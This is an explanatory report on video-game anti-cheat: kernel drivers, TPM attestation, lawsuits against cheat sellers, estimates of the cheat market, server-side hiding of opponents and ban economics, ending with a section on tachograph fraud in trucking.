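Between September and December 2023, Collins and colleagues ran 14 tests to compare the anti-cheat systems of 11 popular shooters from different companies. Two tests checked whether the company banned accounts and whether it also identified the computer. One checked whether the system detected changed game files. Three inserted harmless code into the running game in different ways, and four measured how well the game resisted analysis tools. The last four tested protection of the kernel.

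They ran the tests in the game's menu and during matches, and waited up to two full games for a reaction. They then ranked the systems by what each one stopped and how severely it responded. To see whether the ranking mattered in practice, they compared it with each game's average cheat price across 21 sites and with the uptimes from their 37 days of status pages. Sellers use these pages to tell customers whether a cheat is working or likely to get them caught.

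| Game | Where the anti-cheat runs | Rank by strength | Average cheat uptime | Cheats tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from start-up | 1 | 50.0% | 17 |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 2 | 69.8% | 29 |
| Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 3 | 87.7% | 9 |
| Rainbow Six Siege | Kernel | 4 | 83.3% | 16 |
| The Finals | Kernel | 5 | 83.4% | 17 |
| Overwatch 2 | Ordinary program | 6 | 73.8% | 10 |
| Apex Legends | Kernel | 7 | 77.2% | 25 |
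| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 8 | 72.4% | 15 |
| Counter-Strike 2 | Ordinary program | 9 | 86.2% | 11 |
| Team Fortress 2 | Ordinary program | 9 | 100% | 1 |
| Battlefield 1 | Server only | 11 | 98.0% | 3 |

Sellers offered cheats for every game, but cheats for games with stronger anti-cheat cost more and worked less often. Anti-cheat strength had a correlation of 0.948 with the average price of a cheat and -0.765 with its uptime. The popularity of the game does not explain the difference in price, because the number of players had almost no correlation with it (-0.101).

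Downtime raises the real price further. Someone who pays $60 for a month gets about 15 days on which the cheat works in Valorant and 26 in Counter-Strike 2, which comes to $4.00 per working day compared with $2.32. Vanguard made cheating in Valorant less reliable for the average buyer. But at least one cheat stayed up for all 37 days in every game except Rainbow Six Siege, so a Valorant customer who found the right seller would have had no downtime.

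### What the correlations can support

The correlations are based on only eleven games. By the standard formula for a random sample, the 95% range is about 0.81 to 0.99 for the price correlation and -0.94 to -0.31 for the uptime correlation. The true uncertainty is larger because the games are not a random sample and several share an anti-cheat system. Averaging prices across sites also removed a lot of variation between sellers, which had weakened the correlations when Collins and colleagues counted every cheat separately.

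Valorant strongly influences the uptime result. The correlation, calculated from the ranks in the table instead of the original scores, is about -0.70 with Valorant and -0.56 without it. From Battlefield 2042 down to Warzone, cheats for the better-defended games were generally up more of the time, the reverse of the overall pattern. In that range, how often a company changes its game may matter as much as how well the anti-cheat performs in a test. When The Finals received a small update during the study, half of its tracked cheats went down within a day. After a larger update a few days later, five cheats went offline for two to seven days. This before-and-after evidence is limited, but differences between games cannot explain it.

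The correlation also does not establish cause. A company that expects people to pay a lot to cheat at its game has good reason to buy strong anti-cheat, so the value of winning could raise both the price of cheats and the strength of the defence. The game's age is another possible factor, but the published figures for it contain an error. They show age correlating at 0.443 with cheat price and at -0.297 with anti-cheat strength, which is impossible if both figures cover the same 11 games, because price and strength rise and fall almost together. If the first figure is missing a minus sign, newer games tended to have both stronger anti-cheat and more expensive cheats.

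The tests left out server-side systems and, for ethical reasons, used harmless code instead of real cheats. Both choices put Valve at a disadvantage, because it relies on the server-side VACnet and on scanning for known cheats. Counter-Strike 2's low rank therefore reflects only part of its defences, while its uptime of 86.2% reflects everything Valve did.

Overwatch 2 is an exception. Its anti-cheat has no kernel access, yet the game ranked sixth, above two games whose anti-cheat does, and its cheats were expensive. Its maker, Blizzard, banned accounts for lighter offences than other companies did and required a new phone number for each new account. Warzone had a kernel driver but failed all four kernel tests, and its maker neither banned strictly nor tied bans to the computer. Kernel access seems to help a company that uses it well, but Blizzard got a similar result with strict bans and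 the phone number requirement.

### How much cheaters spend

Collins and colleagues extended their estimate of the number of cheat buyers to the revenue of the 80 sites:

$$\text{monthly revenue} = \text{visits} \times \text{share of visits that end in a purchase} \times \text{average monthly price}.$$

One large site had 197,463 visits a month and an average price of $92.43. Online shops generally turn between 0.7% and 4% of visits into sales, so the site would earn between about $128,000 and $730,000 a month. The total for all 80 sites was between $12.8 million and $73.2 million a year.

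The top of that range is 5.7 times the bottom, the same as the ratio of 4% to 0.7%. All of the stated uncertainty therefore comes from one number borrowed from ordinary shops, which cheat sites may not resemble. Existing customers come back to check whether their cheat is working, which adds visits without sales. The estimate also leaves out Asian sites, private sales and free cheats. At either end of the range, it implies the average customer spends about $35 a month, so even a small seller with 1,000 customers could afford a full-time developer or two.

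### What kernel access costs everyone else

An error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but an error in a kernel driver can bring down the whole computer. The worst example so far was in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, whose software also ran in the kernel, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines.

Vanguard's early problems were milder. In 2020 it blocked some drivers that cheaters were exploiting, including one that controlled keyboard lighting. Honest owners of those keyboards lost the lighting until the manufacturer released a safer driver. Players also objected to a program with such powers running all day. Within weeks, according to Engadget's *'Valorant' update lets players disable its anti-cheat software*, Riot added an icon that showed when Vanguard was running and let players switch it off.

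Sony BMG's hidden program had made "rootkit" a household word in 2005, and players soon used it for kernel anti-cheat too. Dorner and Klausner (2024), in *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, examined whether the comparison was fair. They drew up seven properties of rootkits:

- evading security tools or analysis
- disguising its own code
- starting with the operating system or before it
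- allowing remote control
- sending out data
- manipulating network traffic
- being hard to remove

Each property earned a system one point, and any system with four or more points counted as rootkit-like. Epic Games' Easy Anti-Cheat scored two and BattlEye scored three. Vanguard scored four, and FACEIT, a service for competitive Counter-Strike, scored five.

The scale measures what the software does, regardless of its purpose. Flame, a spying program that security researchers found in the Middle East in 2012, also scored five. All four anti-cheat systems got a point for disguising their code and another for sending out data, so the label depended on the remaining five properties. Dorner and Klausner relied on published analyses by security researchers and cheat developers, and gave a point only where these contained clear evidence, so a secretive system could score too low.

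Even so, they identified real risks. Riot can disable or remove Vanguard remotely if someone finds a serious flaw in it, but an attacker who hijacked that function could gain access to the kernel of every player's computer. FACEIT told its users to turn off memory integrity, a Windows feature that keeps unauthorized code out of the kernel, so that it could more easily monitor some processes for cheating. Turning it off left users more exposed to ordinary malware.

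The rootkit scores also suggest that a stronger defence does not always have to be more intrusive. Fortnite used Easy Anti-Cheat and BattlEye, neither of which crossed the threshold, and came second in the tests by Collins and colleagues. But its cheats were up much more often than Valorant's, so loading anti-cheat at start-up may have given Riot an advantage that Fortnite's two systems together could not match.

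European law may limit what such programs can scan. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) cites a legal analysis by Greidanus, who argues that scanning beyond the game's own process generally requires the player's informed consent. Greidanus found that most games' policies mention such scanning only vaguely.

Linux users cannot play games that require Vanguard, because it does not run on Linux. They can change the kernel themselves, and Riot saw no adequate way to check it. When Riot brought Vanguard to League, it counted just over 800 Linux users in a day and decided that supporting them was not worth the risk. The few players who lost access could not restore it by changing their settings.

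### A machine designed by the monitor's owner

A console maker chooses the processor, writes the operating system and signs every game, so it has much more control than an anti-cheat company does on Windows, but it still can't stop customers from opening the console. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) describes a talk by Tony Chen, who worked on the Xbox One's security at Microsoft. A console has to withstand attacks by its owner, whereas security on a PC normally protects the owner from outsiders.

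Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) says that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, but that nobody had done so with the Xbox One in almost six years. Chen said the same of Sony's PlayStation 4, but by 2018 people were running copied games on PlayStation 4s with older software, so hardware design alone was not enough to prevent piracy.

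Chen credited a custom chip that Microsoft developed with the processor company AMD, and a rule that this chip should trust no data from outside itself. The rule covered the hard disk, the flash storage and even the console's working memory, all of which an owner can reach with the right tools. *Hardening With Hardware*, a Microsoft presentation (Weston, 2018), lists built-in encryption and protection against physical attacks among the features of the later Xbox One X. It also quotes an old computer security rule, that a computer is no longer yours once a "bad guy" has unrestricted physical access to it, and comments, "We aspire to do more".

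Microsoft also planned for breaks. According to the abstract of RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), Microsoft protected each layer of the system separately and could replace almost all of them. It changed the encryption keys too, so breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt later updates and games. AACS and BD+ had tried to limit breaks on Blu-ray in a similar way, but every disc that attackers decrypted stayed decrypted. A console owner who stays on an old, broken version, however, loses access to new games and online play.

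Microsoft could not update the first code that runs when the console starts, because it is burned into the chip, so the company kept that code as small and simple as possible. In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a physical attack on this code. TechSpot described the attack as the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences, and Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026) noted that it had taken over 12 years. An earlier exploit, in 2024, had given hobbyists control of the part of the system that runs apps, but not the part that runs games, and Microsoft closed it with an update.

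No update can fix the 2026 break, but it affects only the original model, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls it impractical for widespread use. Each owner would have to work on the console's electronics, so the break lacks the easy distribution that makes a class break so damaging. Microsoft had also been selling a successor since 2020, and few people were still buying games for the old console. The protection therefore held until most of the value it protected was gone, which Denuvo's protection failed to do in early 2026.

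The Xbox One's security may have lasted as long as it did partly because skilled people had less reason to attack it. Many people who broke earlier consoles wanted to run their own software, much as Jon Johansen wanted to watch DVDs on Linux. From 2016, Microsoft let Xbox One owners run their own software for a small fee. Most of the console's games were also available on PC, where they were easier to pirate. No one can say how much longer the console lasted because of these two factors.

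### How a server can check a player's machine

Ordinary PCs have gradually acquired some of the same protections. Secure Boot checks the program that loads Windows. The computer's firmware, which runs before anything else, holds public keys from trusted companies. It uses these keys to check the program's signature and runs the program only if the signature is valid. To start an altered version of Windows, an evader would need Microsoft's private key to sign it.

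A server on the other side of the internet can't simply take the computer's word that Secure Boot was on. This is where the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) comes in. It is a small security processor, either on a separate chip or inside the main one, and it keeps a record of what the machine loaded. Before each piece of software runs, the piece before it computes a hash of the new one and sends it to the TPM. The TPM cannot overwrite its record with a value of the software's choosing, but only combine the old value with the new hash:

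$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m).$$

Here $R$ is the record, $m$ is the hash of the software about to run, $\|$ means that the two are joined, and $H$ is a hash function. If the computer loads firmware $a$, then a boot program $b$ and then the kernel $c$, the record ends as

$$R = H(H(H(0 \,\|\, a) \,\|\, b) \,\|\, c).$$

If someone replaces $b$ with an altered program, the record will have a different value, and no program that runs later can restore the expected one. To do so, it would have to find an input that produces a particular 256-bit number, which is far beyond any computer. Restarting the machine clears the record, but the measurements then begin again.

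Gedela and Yaswanth (2026), in *TPM-Attest*, built a system for Linux games that shows how a server can use this record:

1. The server sends the player's computer a new random number.
2. The TPM signs the number and its record with a key that never leaves it.
3. The server checks that the signature comes from a genuine TPM and contains the number it just sent, so the player can't reuse an old answer.
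4. It compares the record with the values it accepts, and admits the player only if they match.

The first check took about 15 seconds on an ordinary desktop and later ones about three. The system had no kernel driver and did not search the player's memory. But it needed a list of acceptable software in advance, so every legitimate update would create work for whoever maintained the list.

Attestation vouches for how a machine started, not for everything connected to it.

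The TPM also makes a good identifier for a hardware ban because each one has a unique key from the factory. FACEIT identified a computer by its network hardware and the serial number of its first disk, identifiers that Dorner and Klausner considered weak. Riot requires a TPM inside the main processor for some suspicious accounts, because a separate chip can cost as little as $5 to replace. Koskinas wanted a banned player to have to buy a new processor. A cheater could once replace a banned free account for almost nothing, but may now have to spend hundreds of dollars on hardware. The ban stays with the processor, so someone who buys a used computer could inherit it.

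As with AACS, an operator can revoke one stolen TPM key without affecting other players. But the operator now depends on Microsoft and dozens of hardware makers. Zahk writes in *Riot Vanguard patches critical motherboard security flaw exploited by cheaters* that Riot found motherboards from major manufacturers reported a protection as active when it had failed to start properly. Riot could not repair the firmware, so the manufacturers had to issue updates.

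### Battlefield 6 closes an exception

EA required Secure Boot for Battlefield 6 on PC from the start. *Secure Boot Information* (EA, 2025) says this would help against cheats that load before Windows has fully started, and would let EA use related features such as the TPM. EA was more lenient about TPM 2.0, the current version, because some honest players had trouble getting it to work. Cheaters exploited this leniency during the third season, in the summer of 2026.

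EA first worked with manufacturers to fix the compatibility problems. It then warned players whose machines did not comply, about 1% of those active, but let them keep playing. Strict enforcement began on August 28. Kicevski (2026) reported in *Battlefield 6 Will Tighten Anti-Cheat Rules for Season 4* that 98.76% of players already met the requirement. EA said that most of the other 1.24% were using emulators, faking compliance or connected in some way with bots or cheats.

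The number of honest players shut out depends on how large "a majority" is. Among a million players, 12,400 would fail the check. If 90% of them were evaders, 1,240 honest players would be shut out, but if only 51% were, about 6,100 would be. EA also counted everyone who used an emulator as a suspect, though some may have had no interest in cheating. Many honest players can fix the problem by updating their firmware or changing a setting, so wrongly blocking them does less harm than wrongly banning them.

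The match infection rate was 3.41% in September, compared with 4.62% at the end of June under EA's revised definition. The drop is encouraging, but the new season also brought other changes, including warnings about more kinds of prohibited software and accessories. Cheaters may also need time to adapt, and in May they needed about a week.

Since launch, the game's official requirements have also included memory integrity and the isolated area of memory in which Windows runs it, but by August EA had not enforced either. It was considering enforcing them only for accounts with suspicious activity, ranked matches or official tournaments. This would spare most honest players the trouble of meeting them and still make cheating harder where it does the most damage.

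### Less power for the anti-cheat company

On June 24, 2026, Riot began to let some players run Vanguard only while they play. This became possible because Microsoft added a record of drivers to Windows 11. Windows now reports each driver it loads to the TPM, as it does the software that runs at start-up. When Vanguard starts with the game, it can read this record to check whether a dangerous driver has loaded since the computer started, so it no longer has to run from start-up itself.

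Players must have a recent version of Windows 11 and turn on several protections, including Secure Boot, the TPM and memory integrity. Tom's Hardware's *Riot Vanguard adds an on-demand mode that stops anti-cheat loading at boot* reports that 34.33% of players had machines that already qualified, and that this share was rising by one or two percentage points a month. At that rate it would reach about 40% to 45% by December. Only about 3% of players lack the necessary hardware. Everyone else could qualify by changing settings or updating Windows, though some settings are in firmware menus that many people find hard to use.

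The new mode is optional, and Vanguard still loads at start-up by default. By Dorner and Klausner's count, switching to the new mode would reduce Vanguard's score from four to three, below their threshold for a rootkit-like program. The driver has as much power as before while the game is running, so the result depends partly on where they set the threshold. But many people had objected to the driver running while they worked or used a bank's website, and in the new mode it no longer does.

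Riot's approach also reverses what FACEIT once demanded of its users. Riot rewards players for turning on protections that make their computers safer from ordinary malware, and it needs to collect less information itself. The record contains only the names and hashes of drivers.

Microsoft is also reducing the number of drivers that cheaters can exploit. In March 2026 it announced that Windows would stop trusting drivers signed under an old programme, except for a list of reputable ones (OSnews, *Microsoft removes trust for drivers signed with the cross-signed driver program*). On each Windows 11 computer, the new rule first runs without blocking anything for at least 100 hours of use and three restarts. Microsoft then activates it only if it would not block a critical driver. Riot had no such trial period in 2020 and learned about the keyboards from its customers.

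Epic plans to use attestation to bring protected games to Linux. Epic Games' *Awesome Gaming on Linux Without Cheating* (October 14, 2026) explains that many developers had not allowed their games to run on Linux because Easy Anti-Cheat protected them less well there than on Windows. The new Linux version will have no kernel driver of its own. It will require Secure Boot, a TPM record of the start-up, a kernel signed with a key on Epic's list, and settings that stop even the computer's owner from altering the running kernel. Its monitoring program will run only during a protected game. Epic intends to test the new version in Fortnite before offering it to other developers.

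This will take away some of the freedom that attracts many users to Linux. People who build their own kernel can still use it for everything else, but they will have to start the computer with an approved one to play. Epic will at first decide which organizations' keys to accept, though it wants to publish the list and let others propose additions. The number of excluded players who can return will depend largely on whether the makers of the popular versions of Linux adopt the required settings by default.

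## Suing cheat sellers and withholding game data, 2010 to 2026

Secure Boot, attestation and kernel drivers help a game company find cheats or keep them off a player's computer. The company can also sue the people who sell cheats, and it can stop sending players' computers the information that a cheat would reveal. Both responses can work against cheats the company never finds.

### Glider, Bossland and Destiny 2

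In 2005 Michael Donnelly began selling Glider, a bot for World of Warcraft. When Blizzard's scanner, Warden, started to detect Glider, Donnelly's company MDY altered the bot to evade it. MDY also sold a subscription called Glider Elite with extra protection against Warden, according to the legal news site Mondaq. By 2008 MDY had sold about 120,000 licences for $3.5 million. According to the law firm Proskauer (2011), Blizzard sent lawyers to Donnelly's home to demand that he stop selling Glider. MDY responded by asking a court to declare that Glider did not infringe Blizzard's copyrights.

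In *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc.* (2010), the Ninth Circuit rejected Blizzard's copyright claim. Players who used bots broke their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright, so MDY was not liable for helping them. But the court held that Warden controlled access to the live game on Blizzard's servers, and that the DMCA therefore made it illegal to sell a tool for getting round it. Warden thus gave Blizzard a legal claim even while it was failing to detect Glider, much as CSS had done for the film studios. MDY had already suspended sales in 2009 under a trial court order.

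Bossland, a German company, sold bots for several Blizzard games. After years of litigation, Germany's highest civil court ruled in January 2017 that selling the World of Warcraft bots was unfair competition. Three months later an American court ordered Bossland, which had stopped defending itself there, to pay about $8.6 million. The DMCA allows damages of $200 to $2,500 per violation, and the court applied the minimum to 42,818 sales. Bossland gave up its Blizzard bots around the end of that year. The German rulings probably influenced that decision more than the American judgment did, because they applied where the company worked.

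Bungie, the maker of the online shooter Destiny 2, had very uneven results against cheat sellers. The company behind the Wallhax cheats agreed to a $13.5 million judgment in 2022, and Bungie won a $6.7 million default judgment against LaviCheats in 2023. A third seller, AimJunkies, contested Bungie's claims, and a judge at first dismissed most of the copyright claims. An arbitrator then awarded Bungie about $4.4 million, mainly for circumvention, and in 2024 a jury awarded it $63,210 for copyright infringement involving the same cheat.

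A large court judgment may not shut down a cheat seller. In 2020 Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, took legal action against CxCheats, which stopped selling cheats for the game and apologized. EngineOwning, a bigger seller, carried on, and its administrator said the developers would continue to "work on the detection", according to PC Gamer's *20,000 Call of Duty: Warzone cheaters were banned on Monday*. Activision won a judgment of more than $14 million against EngineOwning in 2024, Notebookcheck reports, but EngineOwning's site was still selling cheats when the court ruled.

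Cheat sellers need a brand, a way to take payments and customer support, so they are easier to find than voices38, the cracker whom Denuvo could not identify. But finding a seller helps only if a court can enforce a judgment where the seller lives or keeps money. Tournament cheaters are easier to reach because they have to claim their prizes. Epic Games won a $175,000 judgment in 2025 against a Fortnite tournament player who had ignored its lawsuit.

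### Criminal law in South Korea and China

Unlike game companies, police can search homes, seize money and arrest people. An amendment to South Korea's game industry law made it a crime, from 2017, to make or distribute unauthorized programs for a game. In early 2018 police in Seoul arrested 13 people after a year-long investigation into cheats for Blizzard's shooter Overwatch.

Chinese prosecutors have relied on general computer crime laws, including a ban on supplying tools for breaking into or illegally controlling computer systems. AFK Gaming's *The War Against The Billion Dollar Video Game Cheats Industry* describes police campaigns against cheat sellers, including one in 2020, and a joint operation by police and Tencent, China's largest games company, that closed what may have been the biggest cheat business ever. The business had taken in about $76 million by the time police announced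 its closure in 2021.

Still, Tencent estimated in 2020 that cheats for PC and mobile games were a market worth more than $293 million a year in China (Ye, 2020, *China's market for gaming cheats tops US$293mil despite crackdown*). This shows that the risk of prison had not driven most sellers out of business, though a single estimate cannot show whether the arrests made the market smaller than it would otherwise have been.

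### Counting closed sellers

Activision now treats legal action as a regular part of its anti-cheat work. In September 2026 its anti-cheat team, RICOCHET, announced that it had disrupted more than 375 reseller operations, sent more than 80 cease-and-desist demands and helped shut down 31 primary vendors (Burdette, 2026, *Activision publishes new RICOCHET anti-cheat update a month away from Modern Warfare*). Activision had announced similar totals in August without saying what period they covered (Kicevski, 2026, *Call of Duty's RICOCHET Lead Took Questions on Cheating and Ranked Play*).

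Two of these sellers, Zenith and Devware, apologized and shut down permanently after Activision sued, according to EAA FPS News' *Activision、チート組織「Zenith」「Devware」を訴訟で撃破。本人が謝罪しサービス恒久停止* (2026). In August, Activision had a demand delivered to an alleged cheat maker's home in Ohio and published the footage. Elocarry then only paused its Call of Duty sales while it "reviewed internally" what to do, TechSpot (2026) reported.

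Disrupting a reseller is also much easier than closing one. Windows Central reported that in the first month after Black Ops 7's release in late 2025, Activision counted 39 disrupted resellers but only five that closed, along with three primary vendors.

Closing resellers may barely affect supply, because one cheat can be sold under many names. Kicevski (2026) explained in *Call of Duty's RICOCHET Team Details Its Fight* that developers often avoid direct contact with customers and sell through vendors and resellers. Suppose ten developers each sell one cheat through ten different resellers. If a publisher closes 30 of the 100 resellers at random, the chance that a particular cheat loses all ten of its resellers is about two in a million. Stopping three of the developers would remove three cheats and leave 30 resellers with nothing to sell.

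The RICOCHET team acknowledged that replacements also appear quickly after vendors close, according to 3DM's *《使命召唤》反作弊团队已干扰375个作弊相关实体运营* (2026). Cheat prices and uptimes would therefore be a better measure of success than closures. Activision did report one sign of scarcity during the public test of Black Ops 7, when major sellers labelled their products "unusable" or "detected" (MP1st's *Black Ops 7 Anti-Cheat Seems to Be Working*). But the game had also introduced stricter hardware requirements, so the lawsuits were probably not the main cause.

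### How large is the cheat market?

The figure of $8.5 billion a year comes from Intorqa, a firm that sells information about cheat makers to game publishers. It is the middle estimate in a range from $5.1 billion to $13.8 billion, according to TechSpot's *Activision says the global video game cheat market could be worth* (2026). SecurityBrief UK's *Video game cheat economy grows into USD $8.5bn giant* (2026) reports that Intorqa looked at cheat prices for 15 large games, the ban numbers that studios publish, and 70 marketplaces and their web traffic.

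Collins and colleagues' estimate of $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year is at least a hundred times smaller. About $5 billion of the $8.5 billion comes from related services, such as selling accounts, disguising a banned computer, and boosting, in which a customer pays someone to raise an account's rank. The remaining $3.5 billion comes from cheats, including those for mobile games and online role-playing games, while Collins and colleagues studied only shooters.

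| Estimate | What it covers | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| Intorqa, 2026 | Cheats and related services | $8.5 billion |
| Intorqa, 2026 | Cheat subscriptions for 15 games | $3.5 billion |
| Intorqa, 2026 | The shooters and battle royale games among them (61%) | about $2.1 billion |
| Tencent, 2020 | Cheats for PC and mobile games in China | over $0.29 billion |
| Collins and colleagues, 2023 data | 80 websites, mostly European and North American | $0.013 to $0.073 billion |

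Even the figure for shooters is 29 to 167 times what Collins and colleagues found. They left out Asian sites and private sales, and Tencent's estimate suggests that China alone could add several times their total. The market may also have grown since 2023. Nobody has separated these effects from differences in method, so we can't tell from the two estimates how fast the market grew or which is more accurate.

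Intorqa put the average price of common cheats at $34 a month, or $408 a year. At that price, its $3.5 billion estimate would require about 8.6 million customers paying all year. Publishers banned an average of 413,000 players a month in the 15 games. Even if all of them were paying customers, the average customer would be banned only about once every 21 months. Either most paying cheaters avoid detection for a long time or the estimate is too high. Intorqa benefits when publishers think the problem is large, and nobody outside the business can easily check its figure.

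### Hiding opponents from the player's computer

Film studios can't withhold a film from a customer who has paid to watch it, but players of a shooter need an opponent's position only when they could see or hear that opponent. Many games still send every position to every player's computer and rely on the game software there to draw only what should be visible, so a cheat called a wallhack can show the hidden opponents too.

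Valorant's server holds back the positions of hidden opponents. Chamberlain, who led the game's anti-cheat work, adapted the idea from League of Legends, where wallhacks were not a problem because the server already withheld this data. In the first version, the server drew a line from each player's viewpoint to the centre of every other character or object before sending an update. If a wall blocked the line, the server withheld the update and sent the player's computer only an instruction to hide the object.

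This version made opponents appear too late, because a shoulder often came into view before there was a clear line to the middle of the body. Chamberlain then tried ten lines per object, which was better but still missed some visible opponents and took far too much computing. With more than 350 checks per update and 128 updates a second, a single match needed about 450,000 lines a second. The checks used half of the server's working time and effectively cut its update rate to 64 a second.

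Chamberlain solved this with a table that Riot calculates in advance. For every pair of small cells on the map, the table records whether any part of one is visible from any part of the other, so the server only has to look up the answer during a match. Together with some smaller savings, this reduced the load to less than 2% of the server's working time. The server also had fewer messages to send.

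Network delay makes it impossible to hide an opponent until the exact moment of appearance. If the server waited that long, the opponent would already be in view by the time the message arrived. Valorant's server therefore predicts movement over a "look-ahead" time longer than the expected delay. If $v$ is an opponent's speed and $\tau$ is the look-ahead time, the position goes out when the opponent is about

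$$d = v\tau$$

from coming into view. At 6 metres a second and a look-ahead of 0.15 seconds, this is 0.9 metres. Someone with a wallhack would get about 0.15 seconds of warning, plus a little more because the cells are coarse. A shorter look-ahead would reduce the warning but make opponents pop into view for honest players with slow connections.

This protection works equally well against a public cheat and one that a developer wrote for a single customer, and it cannot ban an innocent person. But it leaves several kinds of cheating possible:

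- An aimbot can still aim at any opponent who is in view.
- A cheat may still reveal someone whose footsteps the game has to play, because the computer needs to know where the sound comes from.
- A bot can play perfectly well with the same information as an honest player.

Designers also have to plan early for withholding data. When an opponent began defusing a bomb out of sight, a player who came round the corner saw the opponent standing normally, because the server had never sent the start of the action. Riot's engineers built a general system that lets the player's computer catch up on such actions. Chamberlain said they were able to do this because they started early in the game's development, before the other systems were finished.

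Failures can also go unnoticed, since nothing looks wrong to honest players when the server sends too much. Chamberlain wrote wallhacks to test the system and tracked how long opponents' positions were available in real matches. The figures for one character, Jett, were much too high because an inaudible sound kept playing after she used one of her abilities. Chamberlain reports that the system drastically reduced how long positions were available, but gives no figure. Valorant had the lowest cheat uptime in the comparison by Collins and colleagues, but Vanguard also protected the game, so the effect of withholding data can't be separated from Vanguard's.

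Activision adopted a similar approach, which it calls server culling, in Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 4, released on October 23, 2026. According to Silva (2026), the developers added extra layers to every map to help the server decide which positions to withhold. Activision also planned to use server culling in DMZ and on future maps for its battle royale game, Warzone, which are much larger than Valorant's.

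Large maps make the calculation harder. Ten players make 90 combinations of a viewer and someone to view, and 100 players make 9,900. A visibility table similarly grows with the square of the number of cells. With 20,000 cells and one bit for each pair, an uncompressed table takes about 25 megabytes. A map with ten times as many cells needs a hundred times as much, or 2.5 gigabytes. Larger cells save space, but the server then reveals positions earlier.

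### The price of a new account

A ban costs a cheater little if a new account is cheap. If a cheat costs $s$ a month, a publisher bans the user $b$ times a year and each return costs $r$, the yearly cost of cheating is

$$12s + br.$$

At Intorqa's average price of $34, this gives:

| Bans per year | Return costs $2 | Return costs $50 | Return costs $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $412 | $508 | $1,008 |
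| 12 | $432 | $1,008 | $4,008 |

When a new account costs $2, as it once did in League of Legends, banning a cheater twelve times a year instead of twice adds only $20 to their yearly costs. At $50 per account, it adds $500. Some cheaters already pay a lot to return. According to 3DM, the RICOCHET team has estimated that a cheater may spend up to $1,000 a year on new accounts and subscriptions.

Charging for the game makes accounts more expensive to replace, and honest players pay only once. Requiring a phone number also makes accounts harder to replace, but some honest players have no suitable number. When Blizzard launched Overwatch 2 in October 2022, it required a phone number from every player and rejected many prepaid phones. After complaints, it dropped the requirement within days for most existing players but kept it for new accounts.

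Activision issued more than 70,000 new hardware bans in August 2026, TechSpot reported. In 2025, it banned more than 800,000 cheaters, an average of roughly 67,000 a month across all types of ban. But the hardware bans may have affected far fewer than 70,000 people, because someone who disguises their computer can receive several. Activision uses attestation to make such disguises harder.

A banned player can return for the price of the cheapest usable account, which is often a stolen one. Some sellers specialize in old accounts, which look less suspicious, or in accounts that are ready for ranked matches. Raising the price of legitimate accounts therefore makes theft more profitable. It also shifts some of the burden to the owners of stolen accounts, who may get them back with a ban. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protects owners and reduces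 the supply of stolen accounts.

### Who checks a ban

In 2022 Activision called bans the biggest deterrent to cheating and said it often issued them in large waves. By September 2026 David Andrews, who leads RICOCHET, preferred to keep cheaters out of matches and quickly remove any who got in. GamerHeadlines' *Call Of Duty Anti-Cheat Boss Explains Ban Reviews* (2026) summarizes an interview in which Andrews expressed the same concern as Valve, that bans help cheat developers work out what a monitor detects. Activision responds by continuing to add detections, sometimes with help from former cheat developers it has hired.

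Automated systems issue the vast majority of Call of Duty bans. Staff review these systems but do not decide every case from scratch. They can examine a player's inputs, look for sudden changes in results over time and replay a whole match. Reviewing a detection rule before using it can catch a general fault, but may not reveal that the rule would flag an innocent player with unusual equipment or software. If 1% of the hardware bans in August were mistakes, 700 computers would have been wrongly shut out.

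Evaders can also turn a monitor against other players. In October 2024 Activision admitted that someone had exploited RICOCHET to get legitimate players banned. It fixed the fault, restored the accounts and said that a small number had been affected. A hacker who claimed responsibility put the number in the thousands.

Players can appeal a ban, but the company that imposed it also decides the appeal and keeps most of the evidence secret. A British player known as b00lin took Activision to court over a Call of Duty ban and won in early 2025, after more than two years. Activision had argued that showing its evidence would reveal too much about its anti-cheat system. The judge ruled that Activision had not proved its case and ordered it to lift the ban.

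## Monitoring drivers, from tachographs to cabin cameras

A game company has to run its anti-cheat software on a computer the player chose and controls. Transport regulators have more power. They can specify the recording device, require it in every lorry, license the workshops that install it and have the police stop vehicles to inspect it, but the driver is still alone with it all day.

European rules generally allow nine hours of driving a day and require a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. Hauliers have a financial reason to ignore these limits, since staff account for 30% to 40% of their operating costs, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011). The assessment cited an industry study that attributed 6% of lorry accidents mainly to fatigue, and American research that attributed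 30% to 40% partly to it.

### From paper discs to satellite positions

| Tachograph | Required in new vehicles from | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1985 (current rules) | A trace of the day's driving on a waxed disc |
| Digital | May 2006 | An encrypted link to the motion sensor, signed records, a personal driver card |
| Smart, first version | June 2019 | Satellite positions, remote checks of passing lorries |
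| Smart, second version | August 2023 | Border crossings, positions at loading and unloading |

In a digital tachograph, a sensor at the gearbox detects movement and reports it over a cable to a unit in the cab. An approved workshop calibrates both parts and seals them, so that a broken seal reveals interference. The unit uses a secret key, which stays inside it, to sign the records that inspectors download. If someone later changes even one minute of a record, the signature no longer matches.

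A valid signature proves only that nobody has altered the record since the unit produced it. If the unit received false data about the vehicle's movement, it will sign a false record. Attestation has a similar limit. To detect false movement data, the Commission changed the specifications from 2009 so that new units had to compare the sensor's data with a second, independent source.

Drivers and workshops were also a weakness. European police and inspection bodies estimated that about 40% of tachograph fraud involved driver cards. Around 30% of the workshops that had serviced paper tachographs had been involved in fraud, and the authorities tried to exclude them when licensing workshops for the digital version. Ordinary audits rarely caught dishonest workshops. Dutch inspectors used a better method: they visited at random just after a calibration and asked for a second one.

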